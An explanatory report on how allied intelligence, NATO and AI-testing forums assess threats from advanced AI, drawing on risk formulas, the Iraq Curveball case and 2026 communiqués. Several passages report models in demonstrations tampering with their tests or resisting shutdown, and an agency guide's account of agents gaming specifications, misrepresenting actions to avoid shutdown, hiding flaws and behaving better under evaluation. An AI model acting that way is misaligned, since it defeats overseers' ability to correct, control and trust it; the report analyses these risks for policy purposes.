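# How allied military and government forums assess the threat from advanced AI

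## The forums, their members and the terms they use

Allied governments discuss the dangers of advanced AI in a few standing forums: intelligence partnerships, NATO committees, regular meetings of security ministers, defence technology pacts and summits on military AI. A network of government bodies that test AI models works alongside these forums. Officials use the forums to compare what their services know, agree on what worries them and sometimes warn the public.

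Most of the meetings are private, so what outsiders can learn about them depends on the kind of source. In August 2026 the home affairs and security ministers of five allied countries met in Sydney. In their communiqué, which the Australian Department of Home Affairs published as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they reported discussing which characteristics of an AI model might call for extra government scrutiny. They did not list the characteristics, state whether they agreed on the subject, or explain what any of them had seen that put it on the agenda.

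### Threat and risk

A threat assessment is a judgement of what an actor could do and intends to do, usually the work of intelligence or defence staff. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, whether or not anyone intends it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, gives the rule of thumb for each that is common in American national security work:

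Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Intelligence analysts assess a threat by considering intent and capability. If a hostile state might use an AI model to break into the control systems of a national power grid and shut the grid down, they ask whether the state wants to do this and whether it could with the model's help. The same blackout could also happen by accident, if a grid operator let a model balance the load and the model misread an unusual evening and disconnected one line after another. Because nobody intended this blackout, the threat is zero, however capable the model is. Taken literally, this means the risk is also zero, even though the blackout happened.

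The Federation warns against taking the formulas literally, and it allows that an AI system could one day become a threat actor in its own right. In practice, though, an organisation that starts by asking who wants to harm it still has no obvious way to classify an unintended blackout.

British officials deal with this by estimating likelihood in two ways. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how they did so for the 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. For an attack, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage. For an accident, the responsible department estimates the percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis. Both percentages go on the same five-point scale, which runs from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each band about five times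 as likely as the one below it.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. Two risks with the same likelihood score can therefore have different chances of occurring in any one year. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year.

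The unintended blackout is now on the chart, but the estimate behind it is weak. Data and modelling depend on past records, and nobody has a long record of advanced AI models running power grids. Officials drew on the voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025, which gives them some evidence for scoring the impact but hardly helps them estimate the likelihood.

The British government also treats AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Departments must then show how chronic risks worsen sudden emergencies. The hostile state's attack fits this scheme easily because it is a cyber attack that AI makes faster and cheaper. The unintended blackout would have to go under another heading, such as power failure or the new category of "digital resilience failure", which officials based on the global IT outage of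 July 2024.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The hostile state's attack is misuse, which means harm that a person or state does using an AI system as a tool. The unintended blackout is an accident, because the model performed badly at a job its operators had given it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators authorised, in ways they cannot reliably stop. The grid example would be a loss of control if a model working on an unrelated task broke into the grid's controls because that helped with the task, and then evaded attempts to shut the model down.

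When the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the evidence in May 2026, it was disputed whether such behaviour would arise on its own. Researchers had run controlled demonstrations in which models with broad goals tampered with the conditions of their own tests or resisted shutdown. Critics replied that the artificial settings and explicit goals encouraged the behaviour. The Federation also noted that specialists use "safety" to refer to accidents, attacks by adversaries or systems with aims of their own, and that the specialists in each area use different tools. Delegations that agree AI safety matters may therefore have different dangers in mind.

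The meaning of "AI" also varies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year. NATO more often refers to emerging and disruptive technologies, its term for new technologies that it expects to change defence. Its list had seven areas in 2019, including AI and autonomy, and now has nine. A NATO paper on AI may be about software that sorts drone footage rather than frontier models.

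### Who meets whom

The table covers the forums in which allied governments are most likely to exchange views on AI. The NATO entries draw largely on NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, a public overview of the bodies that deal with technology. AUKUS is the 2021 defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is best known for submarines but has a second strand of work on advanced technologies. The United States launched the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 for defence ministries that want to use AI responsibly. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023.

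| Forum | Members | Who attends | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Intelligence and cyber security services | Joint cyber guidance, occasional statements by agency heads; intelligence reports stay secret |
| Five Country Ministerial | The same five | Home affairs, interior and security ministers | A communiqué after the meeting |
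| NATO: political bodies | 32 allies | Ambassadors, ministers or leaders in the North Atlantic Council; officials and outside experts in the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Summit declarations; strategies, in full or in summary |
| NATO: military bodies | 32 allies | Chiefs of defence or their delegates in the Military Committee; staff of Allied Command Transformation | Some foresight studies; little of the military advice |
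| NATO: Science and Technology Organization | Allies, with some partner countries | A community of more than 6,000 scientists | Technical reports and surveys of technology trends |
| AUKUS | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Defence ministers, officials and defence scientists | Joint statements, news of trials |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Thirteen states at its start, including Israel, Japan and South Korea | Defence ministry officials | Short joint statements |
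| REAIM summits | No fixed membership; states from several continents | Ministers, officers, companies and academics | Non-binding declarations |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Staff of AI security or safety institutes | Guidance on testing, some joint test findings, essays by members |

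Five Eyes began as a signals intelligence arrangement after the Second World War, and its collection and analysis remain secret. The cyber agencies work more publicly and can issue warnings without disclosing the intelligence behind them. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, they share intelligence on cyber threats and issue joint guidance for companies and infrastructure operators. In June 2026 their heads signed a public warning about AI and cyber attacks, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) posted as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

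The Five Country Ministerial brings together the same five states but different people. Its ministers run borders, policing and domestic security, so they discuss AI alongside drug smuggling and the Olympic Games. They meet annually, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security challenges* (2026), a statement by one of the ministers. The chair changes. Britain chaired the London meeting, held a year before the one in Sydney, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025).

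An AI security or safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. The institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name. NIST, the American standards institute, described the gathering as a technical working meeting that included companies, academics and civil society. The network's mission statement, which Canada's industry department posted as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (ISED), listed shared testing and research on risks among its priorities.

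In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the group's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain took the role of coordinator. The UK government announced the changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members after their 2026 meeting in Seoul. Their first joint guidance covers how to test a model well, including how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. Of these forums, this group has the most direct knowledge of what frontier models can do, but its published work does not rank threats.

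Membership also determines which governments could receive a warning. Britain and the United States belong to every forum in the table. New Zealand belongs to both Five Eyes formats but not to NATO, AUKUS or the institutes' network. Japan and South Korea belong to the network and the AI Partnership for Defense but not to Five Eyes or NATO. A test result and an intelligence report about the same model might therefore reach rather different groups of governments.

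### How an assessment travels

An assessment starts inside one government, where the intelligence services collect information, the country's institute may test a model, and analysts reach a judgement. Assessing AI is harder than counting missiles. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI systems are difficult to observe or verify from outside, and that both states and firms have reasons to exaggerate or hide what their systems can do. Analysts depend heavily on what developers choose to show them.

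The government then decides what to share and with whom. Under originator control, whoever supplied classified information decides who else may see it. If Britain gives Canada a secret report, Canada may not pass it to France without Britain's permission. A paper for all 32 NATO allies can therefore use only what each supplier has cleared for all 32. Such a paper often gives a conclusion without the source or technical detail behind it, so recipients have to decide how far to trust a judgement they cannot check.

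The forums publish text that their members have agreed on. NATO works by consensus, so any ally can hold up a sentence, and the five ministers write as "we". Officials probably settle much of the language beforehand. The Sydney meeting ended on 26 August 2026, and the UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) two days later, which left little time to negotiate a text from scratch. This is an inference from the dates, as no one has published the drafts. Explaining why members withhold warnings or converge on a wrong one requires theory and history.

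The public version, if there is one, comes last. The forums seldom explain what they take out, but the British government explains how it edits its own. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes as classified. For the 2023 edition of the register, officials grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted only each group's average. The hostile state's attack on the grid is one of these risks. *Cyber attack*, the UK Cabinet Office's entry on electricity infrastructure, gives the scenario and an impact score of 5, "catastrophic", but the score is for the whole category of cyber attacks on infrastructure. In 2026 the government published 95 risks and scenarios and acknowledged that it had left out some highly sensitive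 areas.

Outsiders can regularly observe only this last step. They occasionally glimpse the first, when a service publishes its own assessment or a minister has to answer a question. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. In his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would. He did disclose that the science ministry keeps an AI risk register that includes such scenarios, so the British government has considered the danger. He did not say how likely the ministry thinks loss of control is, or whether anyone has shown the register to an ally. Outsiders see least of the sharing stage, usually only through leaks, court cases or archives that open decades later.

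### What the evidence can bear

Theory and historical cases come first. Archives can show, document by document, how allies misjudged an earlier danger, and no current source on AI can do the same. But this evidence shows only that a mechanism exists, not whether it is affecting a meeting about AI this year.

Published texts are the strongest evidence of what governments were willing to endorse. Omissions are much harder to interpret. If a communiqué doesn't mention loss of control, the ministers may never have raised it, they may have disagreed about it, or one of them may have refused to clear the material. Comparing a forum's successive texts helps, since a new phrase at least shows when the members became willing to accept it publicly.

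Foresight studies describe possible futures in a structured way, through interviews, workshops or scenarios. They record which dangers defence planners and their advisers could imagine at the time. It is usually not known whether a minister ever read a given study.

Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis, come closer to decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing criminals who had exploited a fictional government-backed model for cyber attacks. The exercises show how experienced people reason about a problem they are given, but not whether they would have noticed it unprompted, because the organisers chose the problem, in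 this case a crisis that opens with misuse. Model tests are similarly limited, because they measure what a system did under set conditions and testers withhold some of the detail. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute argues for openness in general but for withholding sensitive material on weapons and cyber attacks.

The events of 2026 come closest to a direct test of whether warnings reach governments, because real models caused trouble and some governments heard about it before others. The accounts come from companies defending their conduct, officials arguing for a position, and journalists who often don't name their sources. They are best on dates and on who received access or notice, and weakest on what officials told one another in private.

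## Why allies share or withhold warnings, and how shared assessments go wrong

Allies share intelligence because none of them can collect everything alone and an attack on one often spreads to the others. They withhold it because each extra reader might leak it, or because the information would be useful to a competitor.

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute finds in testing that a new model can break into a power grid's control systems with little human help, and British officials want to warn their allies. Five mechanisms could stop or distort the warning.

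### Five mechanisms

Originator control and the fear of leaks limit what allies share. The British finding might include a method that an attacker could copy, or details that the developer gave in confidence. Britain would probably tell a few close partners a lot and everyone else very little. If allies share AI warnings this way, the Five Eyes governments would probably hear earlier and in more detail than the rest of NATO. But officials can often separate a warning from the secret behind it. Britain could urge every ally to patch a certain control system without explaining how it learned of the flaw. This works well for a software patch, but less well for a claim that a model evaded its developer's controls, because recipients would want to see the evidence before believing it.

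Consensus drafting tends to remove whatever one member disputes. Joint texts on AI are therefore likely to be firm about hostile states and criminals and vague about anything that divides the members, such as loss of control or how to deal with China. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) drew on interviews with senior officials in Brussels and found little agreement on China, partly because France and Germany have deep economic ties there. Yet NATO's main strategy document of 2022 singled out China as a threat for the first time. Members sometimes sign statements that go further than they agree, so strong wording in a communiqué, like an omission, can hide a dispute.

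Assessing threat as capability times intent leaves out accidents, so a forum run by intelligence and security officials will probably notice misuse of AI well before it notices accidents or loss of control. Accident specialists in science or energy ministries have better tools for assessing accidents, but they can't correct an intelligence assessment they haven't seen. The Federation of American Scientists describes two of these tools, neither of which assumes an enemy. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are to be expected where the parts of a system interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, finds that vigilance and constant learning can keep dangerous systems safe for long periods.

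A country that depends on one ally for information has limited means of checking it. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and an ally without its own testers has to rely on Washington's account of what their models can do. It will then probably repeat American mistakes, and lose track of the threat if Washington stops sharing. Herzog and Kunertova found that small countries' delegations at NATO lacked the capacity to make policy on new technologies. They also report that NATO drew up its 2019 plan for these technologies without involving its own Science and Technology Organization. A small state usually gets a better assessment from a large ally than it could produce alone, but it has no second assessment to compare it with. The US government in turn relies on the companies for information about their models. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies build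 the ability to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on private-sector assurances.

The remaining mechanism is repetition. Several reports from one source look like confirmation, and a small calculation shows how large the error can be.

### Three reports or one

Suppose allied officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI model can break into grid controls, and they then receive a report that it can. Suppose also that such a report would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and statisticians call that number the likelihood ratio.

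To update the estimate, officials turn 10% into odds of 1 to 9 and multiply by the ratio for each independent report:

One report: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, or a probability of about 31%

Two independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or 64%

Three independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or about 88%

If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, they would have arrived whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 31%. An official who mistakes them for independent reports will put it at 88%.

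Real cases often fall between the two. An ally may examine the original evidence closely before passing it on, so its report adds some evidence. If each of the later reports had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability would be exactly 50%.

If the British, Canadian and Australian services each write a paper that mentions the same test result from an AI developer's own documentation, a fourth government could read all three papers and count three sources when there is only one. Similarly, if three allies repeat a developer's statement that its model is safe, the developer is still the only source.

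Trained analysts know that separate reports may repeat the same source. In public documents they can check by following the citations, but in secret documents they often can't. When a service hides its source to protect it, it also hides the fact that two reports share that source, so originator control makes repetition harder to detect.

### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They also believed it was making biological agents in mobile facilities. Both judgements were wrong. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel with full access to the agencies' documents, traces the belief in mobile facilities almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball.

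German intelligence controlled the source known as Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005). The Germans passed on what he told them but refused the Americans direct access, saying he would not speak to Americans. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency sent almost 100 of his reports around the American system.

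Analysts also had one report each from three other people who seemed to confirm Curveball's story. One of them recanted in October 2003. American officials had judged another a fabricator by May 2002, but the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again two months later. The Commission also found problems with the third. Images from 2001 contradicted Curveball, but analysts attributed the mismatch to Iraqi deception.

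Analysts knew that the hundred reports came from one man. A December 2000 paper said so and warned that the agencies could not confirm his claims. An October 2001 paper omitted that warning and stated as a judgement that Iraq was producing at least three biological agents. The WMD Commission calls this layering, which means building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward.

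Layering also spread the error to assessments of chemical weapons. Analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons led them back towards their earlier view, because they reasoned that a state hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

The Commission found that CIA reports often gave analysts no way to tell whether a series came from one source or several. The president's daily briefing made this worse, because several items on one topic looked like mounting evidence even when they shared a source.

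Britain made a related mistake. All its assessments of Iraqi biological weapons production relied on intelligence about mobile facilities, and the key reporting came from an allied service. According to Lord Butler's official review, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry (Britain's later public inquiry into the war), British intelligence would have reported the source correctly if it had had direct access to him, and the main evidence that Iraq held recently produced stocks would not have existed. The description of this source fits Curveball. If he was the same man, two allies agreed partly because each had heard his story second-hand. By October 2004 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had formally withdrawn the reporting (Hansard, 2004).

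Separate screening did help once. SIS received the fabricator's report that misled American analysts but never issued it, so it did not enter British assessments.

Secrecy also weakened assessment inside the British government. In September 2002 SIS obtained a new report that seemed to confirm Iraqi production of chemical and biological weapons. To protect a new source, it showed the report only to a very small circle of senior readers. The Iraq Inquiry's report notes that experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff did not see the SIS report, although it played a major role in confirming earlier intelligence. The people who would act on it therefore received it without review by the experts best placed to find a fault.

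The case is a partial exception on consensus drafting, because the American estimate did print dissents, and the WMD Commission thought them at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. For instance, most agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy disagreed, and investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets. But the estimate's wording was a problem. The Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* warns that counting agencies, with a phrase like "most agencies believe", can hide the fact that the dissenter knows more than the majority.

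The Iraq case suggests that the threat formula can also overstate a threat. Analysts assumed hostile intent and never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have abandoned his weapons, so equipment that could serve a weapons programme looked like proof of one. Because Iraq was an adversary, the case cannot show how the formula treats accidents.

Shared assumptions could instead explain much of this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. They were determined not to be fooled again, and in time some analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons. Other major services also believed Iraq had weapons, and they could have reached that view from the same assumptions, without a shared source. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed "groupthink", along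 with dubious defectors and questionable foreign intelligence.

There is strong evidence that shared assumptions contributed to the Curveball failure. CIA operations officers told analysts about possible problems with Curveball, but the analysts went on believing him. Better sharing of warnings was necessary but would not have been enough. Something similar could happen with AI if a government misses one serious danger and then overstates the next.

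An AI developer today is in roughly the position of the German service in the Curveball case, because it controls access to the source and everyone else reads its summaries. But several governments can put the same questions to the same model, whereas only the Germans could question Curveball.

Another part of the Iraq story shows the value of original material. For months the CIA held documents that supposedly recorded an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger without checking whether they were genuine. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it recognised them as forgeries at once. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Allies with access to an AI model could catch some errors just as quickly if they had people able to test it. Their findings would not be fully independent, though, if they all used the same tests.

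### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

German intelligence gave allies its conclusions from the informant Curveball but not access to him. In the 1960s, NATO's nuclear powers also had to choose how much to share with their allies, and they decided to share more, within limits.

By the mid-1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe. West Germany and its neighbours would have been the battlefield in a war, but their ministers knew little about the targets or when the United States would use the weapons. American law restricted what officials could disclose. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed that a small group of allied defence ministers discuss nuclear matters. NATO set up the permanent Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966.

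The group was small at first, with seven members at a time, so that ministers could hold a real discussion. They received briefings on nuclear weapons and commissioned studies of how NATO might use them. In 1969 the allies adopted guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, after British and German officials led the drafting. In about three years West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, went from knowing little about the nuclear plans to helping write the policy.

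The United States still had originator control over what it showed allies, and its president kept the final decision over American weapons. Washington shared more because allies who felt shut out might have sought nuclear weapons of their own, and because the main alternative under discussion was a jointly owned nuclear fleet that few governments really wanted.

Consultation therefore reduced dependence but did not end it. German ministers knew much more than before, but most of what they knew still came from the Americans, and they had few ways to check it. It is also easier to establish which texts the group adopted than how far the briefings changed any minister's mind.

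Allies are in a similar position with AI, because they may suffer from a technology that others control. But differences in ownership weaken the analogy considerably. The US government owned the weapons and wrote the plans, so a defense secretary could decide to brief his colleagues. Private companies own today's frontier models and hold the test results and incident records, and a minister can't share what a company has not told the government. The group also had years to learn about weapons that changed slowly, whereas a briefing on a frontier model may be out of date within months.

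### What practitioners report about sharing cyber threats

The closest recent comparison is cyber threat intelligence, where private firms also know a great deal. In 2025 William & Mary, an American university, organised a one-day workshop on new military technologies with support from the US Mission to NATO. Its partners included King's College London, Carnegie Europe and NATO's cyber defence centre. One session covered how NATO allies share intelligence about cyber threats. Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker, the three student rapporteurs, summarised the discussions without attributing remarks to speakers.

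Participants thought that people usually describe the obstacles to sharing in technical terms, such as incompatible databases, and so overlook trust and organisational culture. They thought that sharing needs both trust that grows slowly and trust that appears in an emergency. Competing aims can undermine either kind, and participants cited the temporary American halt to intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early 2025. An ally that depends on American information about AI can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to AI.

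The session also discussed why cyber warnings seem less urgent than warnings about terrorism. The United States has a "duty to warn" other countries about known threats to life, and American officials followed it even with Russia, which they alerted before the 2024 terrorist attack in Moscow. Cyber threats rarely meet that standard because they don't put anyone's life in obvious and immediate danger. A warning that an AI model behaved strangely in a test probably wouldn't meet it either, until someone could say who might be hurt.

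Participants judged that private firms can see more of the cyber threat landscape than even the most capable governments, but that these firms may withhold information or tools they think give them an advantage over competitors. Participants also noted that NATO members might not share AI capabilities because of classification, security concerns or competition. Suppliers may therefore be reluctant to share for competitive reasons as well as for fear of leaks, and a commercial supplier can withhold information that no government has classified.

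Bekkers and colleagues also record what seemed to help with sharing. Small groups that trust one another can share well even with few resources, and informal networks help when a warning is urgent. NATO's platform for sharing information about malware and the public system for cataloguing software flaws provide a common vocabulary. AI has less of a common vocabulary, so two governments that can refer to a software flaw by the same catalogue number may describe the same odd behaviour in a model quite differently.

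The session recorded practitioners' opinions, and nobody counted how many warnings had arrived or failed to arrive. Its four named experts were two university researchers, a credit union executive and the managing partner of a private firm. The opinions agree with the Iraq case on one point, that passing on more information does little good if the recipients don't know how far to trust it.

### Predictions that later evidence can check

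Each mechanism implies something that outsiders could observe in published texts, exercises or accounts of what governments did in 2026.

| Mechanism | What should appear if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Originator control | Close partners learn of a danger earlier and in more detail than other allies | Allies outside the inner circle receive the same technical detail at about the same time |
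| Consensus drafting | Members publish concerns alone that are missing from the texts they sign together | Joint texts state disputed risks plainly or record who disagreed |
| Capability times intent | Intelligence and security bodies discuss hostile users of AI and seldom mention accidents or loss of control | These bodies rank unintended harm beside misuse without a public incident to prompt them |
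| Dependence on one ally | Allies repeat American judgements, and their knowledge shrinks when access stops | Allies test models themselves and sometimes publish a different result |
| Repeated reports | Assessments from several governments trace back to the same few company documents or tests | Governments reach similar findings from separate tests and say how they did so |

Any of three of these rows could explain a missing sentence about loss of control. The omission alone doesn't show which one applies, but other evidence can narrow it down. If a government raises the danger in its own strategy but the joint communiqué omits it, consensus drafting is the more likely cause. If a country's science ministry tracks the danger but its intelligence service never mentions it, the threat formula is a better explanation. If officials later turn out to have discussed the danger in detail with two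 or three partners, secrecy probably explains the public silence.

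## What the Five Eyes governments have published about AI threats

Between 2024 and August 2026 the Five Eyes governments published three ministerial communiqués, a technical guide to AI agents and a public warning about cyber attacks. The American intelligence agencies also published a threat assessment with a section on AI. Different officials wrote these texts for different readers.

### Three ministerial communiqués

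AI was the first topic in the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2024) and had its own heading. The ministers were most concerned about people using AI to make and spread disinformation, malware, terrorist and violent extremist content, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. They also warned that rapid development could create new security weaknesses "both to and from AI systems". They gave no examples, but a weakness to an AI system might let a criminal fool a bank's fraud detector, while a weakness from one might arise when a model writes faulty code for a hospital. The warning is the closest any of the three communiqués comes to treating an AI system itself as a source of trouble. The ministers promised to keep sharing information about how each government manages AI risks and to continue aligning their work.

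When the ministers met in London a year later, their text had no section on AI. The 2025 text, as published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, has headings on illegal migration, drugs, child sexual abuse, terrorism and foreign interference. It mentions AI three times: as a tool for managing borders, as a means of producing abuse material, and as a technology that both terrorists and the police could use. The ministers didn't explain the change. Migration and drugs came first, so they may have dropped the AI section because other subjects were more pressing at home.

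In Sydney in August 2026, the ministers restored AI's separate section, placing it last of five subjects. AI had a more prominent section in 2024. The ministers also mentioned AI under three other headings in 2026. They wrote that it amplifies threats from hostile states, gives terrorists new ways to recruit, plan and raise money, and helps to drive the growth of online fraud. In the AI section itself, they described the danger as risks to national security "when used by malicious actors".

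In that section, the ministers also wrote only that they had "discussed" the characteristics of a model that "may require additional government scrutiny". Elsewhere in the text that the Australian Department of Home Affairs published, they used stronger verbs, writing that they had "agreed upon" a range of actions against terrorism and "committed" to working more closely with industry on AI. If they had agreed on criteria for scrutiny and wanted to announce it, they would probably have used one of those verbs.

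A government might want to examine a model more closely because it is very good at finding software flaws, because users can easily remove its safeguards, or because it resists shutdown in tests. The first two concerns are about misuse and the third is about loss of control. The ministers' list of characteristics is unpublished, so it is unclear whether they also considered loss of control in private or only malicious actors.

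Most concretely, the ministers promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. They did not specify who should receive access, or how soon. In June, the US government had ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, which gave the allies a recent reason to raise the subject. The ministers also shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises on AI, but did not publish them.

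### The American threat assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives Congress an Annual Threat Assessment each year. The 2026 assessment, published on 18 March, covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year. Most of its section on AI is about competition. The analysts judged that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, and they explained why advanced chips matter to both countries. They also noted that militaries had already used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, and that it could help with weapons design and cyber operations.

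The analysts addressed control of AI in two sentences. In one, they called it essential that humans maintain control of the machines and of how people use AI. In the other, they wrote that military and intelligence uses carry risks of AI autonomy, which careful engineering should reduce before anyone deploys such systems broadly. They attached no likelihood to either concern, although they gave likelihoods elsewhere in the assessment, writing for instance that state hackers and ransomware groups "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. The assessment therefore doesn't show how worried the agencies were about AI autonomy.

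The format of a threat assessment allows analysts to cover accidents. In the passage on biological weapons, they warned that advances in biotechnology could make an unintentional release of pathogens more likely. They could have written a similarly hedged sentence about an AI system that fails or acts on its own.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, was blunter when she presented the assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee. In her written statement, Gabbard (2026) wrote of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", where the machine itself is the threat actor. But she described no case or scenario of this kind. Her one concrete example of an AI-related cyber threat was the misuse of an AI tool in August 2025 by attackers who extorted governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions.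 The assessment's chapter on cyber threats does not mention AI.

*US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), an article on the news site Defense One, compared the assessment with those of the previous two years. It found that AI had become far more prominent, while disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024, had almost disappeared. The article also reported that Gabbard had called the extortion case a Chinese operation, but her written statement mentions only "cyber actors". A commentary in The National Interest (2026) gave the cyber analysis a strong grade but complained that the agencies had hedged on specific operations that adversaries were already running.

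Disinformation also disappeared from the ministerial communiqués. It was the first harm on the ministers' AI list in 2024, but neither later text mentions it. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 might explain this, since Defense One reports that the Trump administration and its party dismantled American efforts against misinformation. In that case, the ministers probably dropped the subject to reach consensus. A more innocent explanation is that they may have moved on once the 2024 elections were over, having noted that year that more people than ever were voting.

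### The guide to AI agents

On 1 May 2026 the five countries' cyber agencies released a guide to agentic AI (CISA, 2026). They use this term for systems that plan and act towards a goal without continuous human involvement, for example by reading emails, approving payments or installing software. The law firm Crowell & Moring called it the first Five Eyes cyber guidance specifically on such systems in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

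The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers far more than hostile users. It sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design, the agent's behaviour, the way agents and tools connect, and the difficulty of working out who or what caused an error. The behaviour group includes specification gaming, in which an agent follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they require reboots. The server would then be easier to attack, even though no hostile user had caused the change.

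Under the heading of deception, the agencies wrote that some AI systems have shown they can give false information or hide what they can do. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal a security flaw instead of reporting it. Agents may also behave better when they appear to be under evaluation, which makes test results less reliable. These concerns are close to loss of control, although the agencies didn't use that phrase. They didn't name any incident as their reason for raising these concerns.

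The passage under the broad heading "Rogue agents" is about agents that an attacker has compromised, for instance by stealing credentials or tampering with a supplier's software. Three of the guide's five worked scenarios also centre on a malicious person, including the one for behaviour risks, in which an insider persuades an update agent to delete firewall logs. In another, a fault in how agents hand tasks to one another leads one of them to pick a malicious or misconfigured tool. Only the scenario about tracing responsibility for an error has no possible attacker.

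The agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They said that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that operators should test whether an agent can get around its safeguards, watch for changes in its goals, and keep a way to undo what it does. They also recommended System Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use to find hazards in how a system's parts interact, including those that can arise without an attacker.

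The guide is still about an organisation's own software. The agencies insisted that companies handle AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This is practical because companies already have people who manage passwords and logs. It also means the agencies assumed that an operator can restrict an agent, watch it and roll it back. They did not consider what a government should do if a developer lost control of a frontier model and the model reached other people's networks.

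### "Not years, it is months"

Seven weeks later the heads of the cyber agencies addressed company leaders directly. Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June, runs to three pages. It has six signatories because the United States supplied two:

- Stephanie Crowe, Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, National Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand
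- Richard Horne, National Cyber Security Centre, United Kingdom
- Nick Andersen, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), United States
- David Imbordino, Cyber Security Directorate of the National Security Agency, United States

All of them except Andersen work within signals intelligence organisations, so they could have had secret evidence behind them.

The heads wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence. Most of the press quoted the next sentence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The heads didn't specify who anticipates this, what industry currently expects, or what will happen within months.

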